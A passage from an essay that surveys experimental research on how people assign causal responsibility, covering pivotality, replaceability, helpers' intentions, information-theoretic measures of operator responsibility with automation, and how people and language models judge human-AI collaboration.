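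Lagnado and colleagues call someone *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different had she acted differently. None of the marksmen was pivotal, but any of them would have been if the other two had not fired. Chockler and Halpern measure a person's responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of changes needed to make that person pivotal. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested this measure with a game in which members of a group counted triangles. It predicted participants' ratings of each player's responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's answer was from the correct number.

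*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) refined the idea in three experiments. Some teams had members who both had to succeed, and others had members who could substitute for each other. Suppose a ferry needs its pilot and at least one of two engineers, and all three stay at home. Changing one other person's choice would make any of them pivotal, so the 1/(*k* + 1) measure gives each 1/2. But the pilot would have been pivotal if either engineer had come to work, whereas each engineer would have been pivotal only if the pilot had come and the other engineer had not. Zultan and colleagues found that people's attributions are sensitive to the number of ways in which someone could have been pivotal, so we should expect people to blame the pilot more.

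Lagnado and colleagues add *criticality*, how important someone seems to the outcome before anybody acts. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) illustrates how this differs from being pivotal, using bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. Each bystander is pivotal, because any one of them could have helped, but each feels less responsible when there are more of them. Criticality can explain this, since none of them seemed essential beforehand.

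The earner is in a similar position. She is pivotal once the AI has paid $250 and left, but she isn't critical before the AI makes its forecast. If people consider both pivotality and criticality, as Lagnado and colleagues think, that may explain why both speakers in *Free to Optimize* sound reasonable.

### Someone else who could have done it

Wu and Gerstenberg's experiments come closest to the case of the idle backup. In their imaginary village, building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw the three villagers who built the ship and others in the same trades who could have replaced them. The instructions emphasised that the three builders had played equal roles.

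The researchers predicted that people would hold a builder less responsible if she was easier to replace. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the chances that each possible replacement would have agreed to help, then:

replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

For example, two possible replacements who each had an even chance of helping give a replaceability of 0.75.

In the first experiment, fifty people rated the builders' responsibility from 0 to 100. The best-fitting line starts at about 88 for a builder nobody could replace and falls by about 28 points if a replacement was certain. The contribution view implies that the rating shouldn't fall, because the builder did the same work, while the dependence view implies that it should fall to zero, because the village would have had its ship anyway. People's average judgement was between the two, nearer to the contribution view.

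Participants also differed in ways the average does not show. Replaceability best explained the ratings of 32 people, but a model based only on contribution did better for the other 18. One participant commented that the ship needed all three professions, so the builders shared the success equally no matter how many other people were available.

In the second experiment, participants also learned how busy the possible replacements were. A builder with four replacements who were probably free got an average responsibility rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for a builder whose four replacements were probably busy. This small difference suggests that people weren't just counting the replacements. The model fits these ratings best if each free villager had a 75% chance of helping. On that estimate, there was a 99.6% chance that at least one of the four would have replaced the first builder, yet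 people still gave her nearly two thirds of the maximum rating.

This doesn't refute Frankfurt's view that Jones is fully responsible despite Black's presence. Other participants rated gears in a machine instead of builders, and their ratings followed the same pattern. Since people don't morally praise gears, at least some participants probably took the question to be about causal responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg likewise say that their model is about causal responsibility. Someone could rate Jones's causal responsibility at 63 and still think he deserves all the blame.

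Unlike the earner's AI, the replacements are also only as capable as the builders, and each could take over only one job. None of the experiments described here includes a far more capable helper who would certainly have produced the whole outcome if the person had done nothing. So we can only guess whether people would assign the earner more or less responsibility than they assigned the builders.

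Wu and Gerstenberg's third experiment concerns how likely the builder herself was to help. According to an earlier theory, responsibility depends on how easily we can imagine someone acting differently, multiplied by how likely this was to change the outcome. They point out that this theory makes a killer who wavers more responsible than one who is completely determined. The 100 student participants tended to give more responsibility to contributors who had been likely to help from the start, though for builders the effect was too uncertain to rely on. If anything, people would give the earner more credit for being dependable, whereas Kaiserman's measure cut her share from 90% to 50%.

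Replaceability also affects what people are willing to do. Wu and Gerstenberg cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants agreed to a mouse's death for money when trading in a market than when deciding individually. In a market, a trader can reason that someone else will do it if she doesn't. The experiment shows that people find this excuse persuasive, but it is hardly evidence that the excuse is good.

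### How people judge the helper

In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg showed people animations in which a player called Red tries to reach a star before time runs out. Another player, Blue, can move boxes out of Red's way or into it. Different groups of participants rated what Blue intended, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, and how responsible Blue was for the outcome.

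In the first experiment, a formula combining intention with the difference Blue made fitted the responsibility ratings best, with a correlation of 0.93:

responsibility = 2.68 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × difference made

Both quantities run from 0 to 100. If Blue clearly meant to help, the formula gives Blue about 97 when Red would certainly have failed without Blue, and still about 72 when Red would have succeeded anyway.

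Intention mattered less in the second experiment, where the players tried to anticipate each other. With the weights from that experiment, a well-meaning but unnecessary helper gets a responsibility rating of only about 43. Wu and colleagues found that participants in that experiment were less certain about Blue's intentions and about what would have happened without Blue. So good intentions may not increase a helper's responsibility by a fixed amount.

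People therefore care about a helper's reasons when they judge the helper, as in the example of the neighbour who clears the snow, whose motive affects how much thanks he deserves. This doesn't show that the helper's reasons affect how far the outcome is the other person's own doing. To test that, researchers would have to vary only Blue's motive and ask how responsible Red was for succeeding, but these experiments asked about Red only when Red failed.

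Blue could also mislead Red, for instance by picking up a box as if to help and then leaving it where it was. Participants noticed such tricks. In the third experiment, the players met twice, and Red failed the second time. Participants who saw both meetings rated Red's responsibility for this failure at 72.7 on average, compared with 44.0 among those who saw only the second. This suggests that people are less willing to excuse someone for misjudging another agent if that person had a chance to learn what the agent was like.

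Judging the earner this way would be unfair if the AI secretly adjusted her mind, because she would have had no warning. Blue also changed only what Red believed, whereas the AI made the earner care more about money. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about Pereboom's neuroscientists, who change how Plum reasons.

### Having the idea and doing the work

On the preference view, someone can direct an outcome while others do all the work. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) asked people about a product that one person had thought of and another had made. Participants thought the maker deserved more of the ownership and the money, even when the participants had supplied the idea themselves. Legal professionals thought the same. This was apparently because people thought the maker had put in more effort. In a further study, makers got more praise for good outcomes but less blame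 for bad ones.

People assign praise and blame differently, which makes it hard to infer a single share of the contribution from their judgements. If the maker contributed more, we would expect her to get more of both.

However, Wu and Gerstenberg cite research in which people hold someone who makes a decision more responsible than whoever carries it out. They suggest this may be because the decider could have found somebody else to do it. The two results are compatible, because someone can have an idea without having the authority to decide. A boss's preference is decisive when her employees must follow her instructions, but a person's preference isn't decisive just because somebody else happens to adopt their idea.

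Neither result shows how people would judge the earner who designs chairs for a machine to build. People who credit makers for their effort might give the machine little credit because its work seems effortless, or give the designer little because she never touched the wood. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by replacing a human maker with a machine and keeping everything else the same.

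### When the system is better than the person

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, try to calculate how much a human operator contributes when an automated system helps with a task. Their measure is based on information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A simple calculation in this spirit divides the uncertainty that remains once we know what the system recommended by the uncertainty we started with:

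operator's share = uncertainty about the outcome, given the recommendation ÷ uncertainty about the outcome

Suppose an inspector accepts or rejects parcels, and her system recommends rejecting half of them. Without knowing the recommendation, we have one bit of uncertainty about her decision on each parcel. If she overrules 10% of the recommendations of each kind, knowing the recommendation still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her share of the responsibility is 47%. If she overrules 1%, her share is 8%, and if she always follows the system, it is zero. As the system becomes more accurate relative to her, she has less reason to overrule it, so her share shrinks.

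Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so they think policies of "keeping humans in the loop" can be misleading. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer and colleagues, 2019) applies the measure to a common fault in a dairy factory, where the automation was far more capable than the operator. Her best strategy was always to follow its indications, so her calculated responsibility was zero.

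On the dependence view, the inspector still had control despite a score of zero if she was free to ignore the system's indications, but she had nothing to add to its judgement. The simple calculation can also give someone too much credit. If the inspector ignored the system and tossed a coin for each parcel, her share would be 100%, though she would not be exercising any judgement. So the calculation shows how far the decisions departed from the system's recommendations, but not whether the operator directed them.

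*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compares the measure with people's behaviour and sense of responsibility in two laboratory experiments. Participants classified items with the help of systems of different ability. The predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility participants took on and how responsible they felt, but the observed values differed from the predicted ones. A strong correlation shows that people recognise when they are contributing less, but not that they know how much they contribute, since it could be just as strong if they always overrated themselves.

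Wu and Gerstenberg describe research in which people tend to claim too much responsibility for joint work, and give others more of it when encouraged to think about what each person did. The earner may therefore not be the best judge of how much she contributed to making her million.

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg studied how people judge responsibility when a person and an AI share a car. The person, Jane, knows about road closures, while the AI knows which streets are congested. Partway through each trip, the AI asks whether they should switch drivers, and Jane decides. Fifty participants watched 16 trips, all of which ended too late, and rated how responsible Jane and the AI were.

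The trips came in pairs. In both trips of a pair, the car took the same route and Jane made the same decision, but only in one would the opposite decision have got her to work on time. Judgements about Jane depended on what would have happened if she had decided differently, but a simpler model based on actual contribution was enough to explain judgements about the AI.

So the same people seem to have applied something like the dependence view to Jane and something like the contribution view to her AI. This may be because people judge humans and machines differently, or because Jane had the final say about who drove and the AI was only her assistant. We would need a version with two humans to find out whether people judge a human assistant the same way.

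Language models, which people increasingly use to evaluate colleagues' work, also seem to favour contribution. Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues gave the box-lifting task to three of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. All three assigned credit and blame mainly according to how much force each person applied. Their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.79 and 0.90 when the box went up, but only between −0.11 and 0.46 when it didn't.

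*Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in ten models from three companies, and the disagreement again appeared mainly in failures. If two contestants exert the same force and fail, people blame the strong one, who held back, more than the weak one, who tried hard. The three OpenAI models blamed the two about equally.
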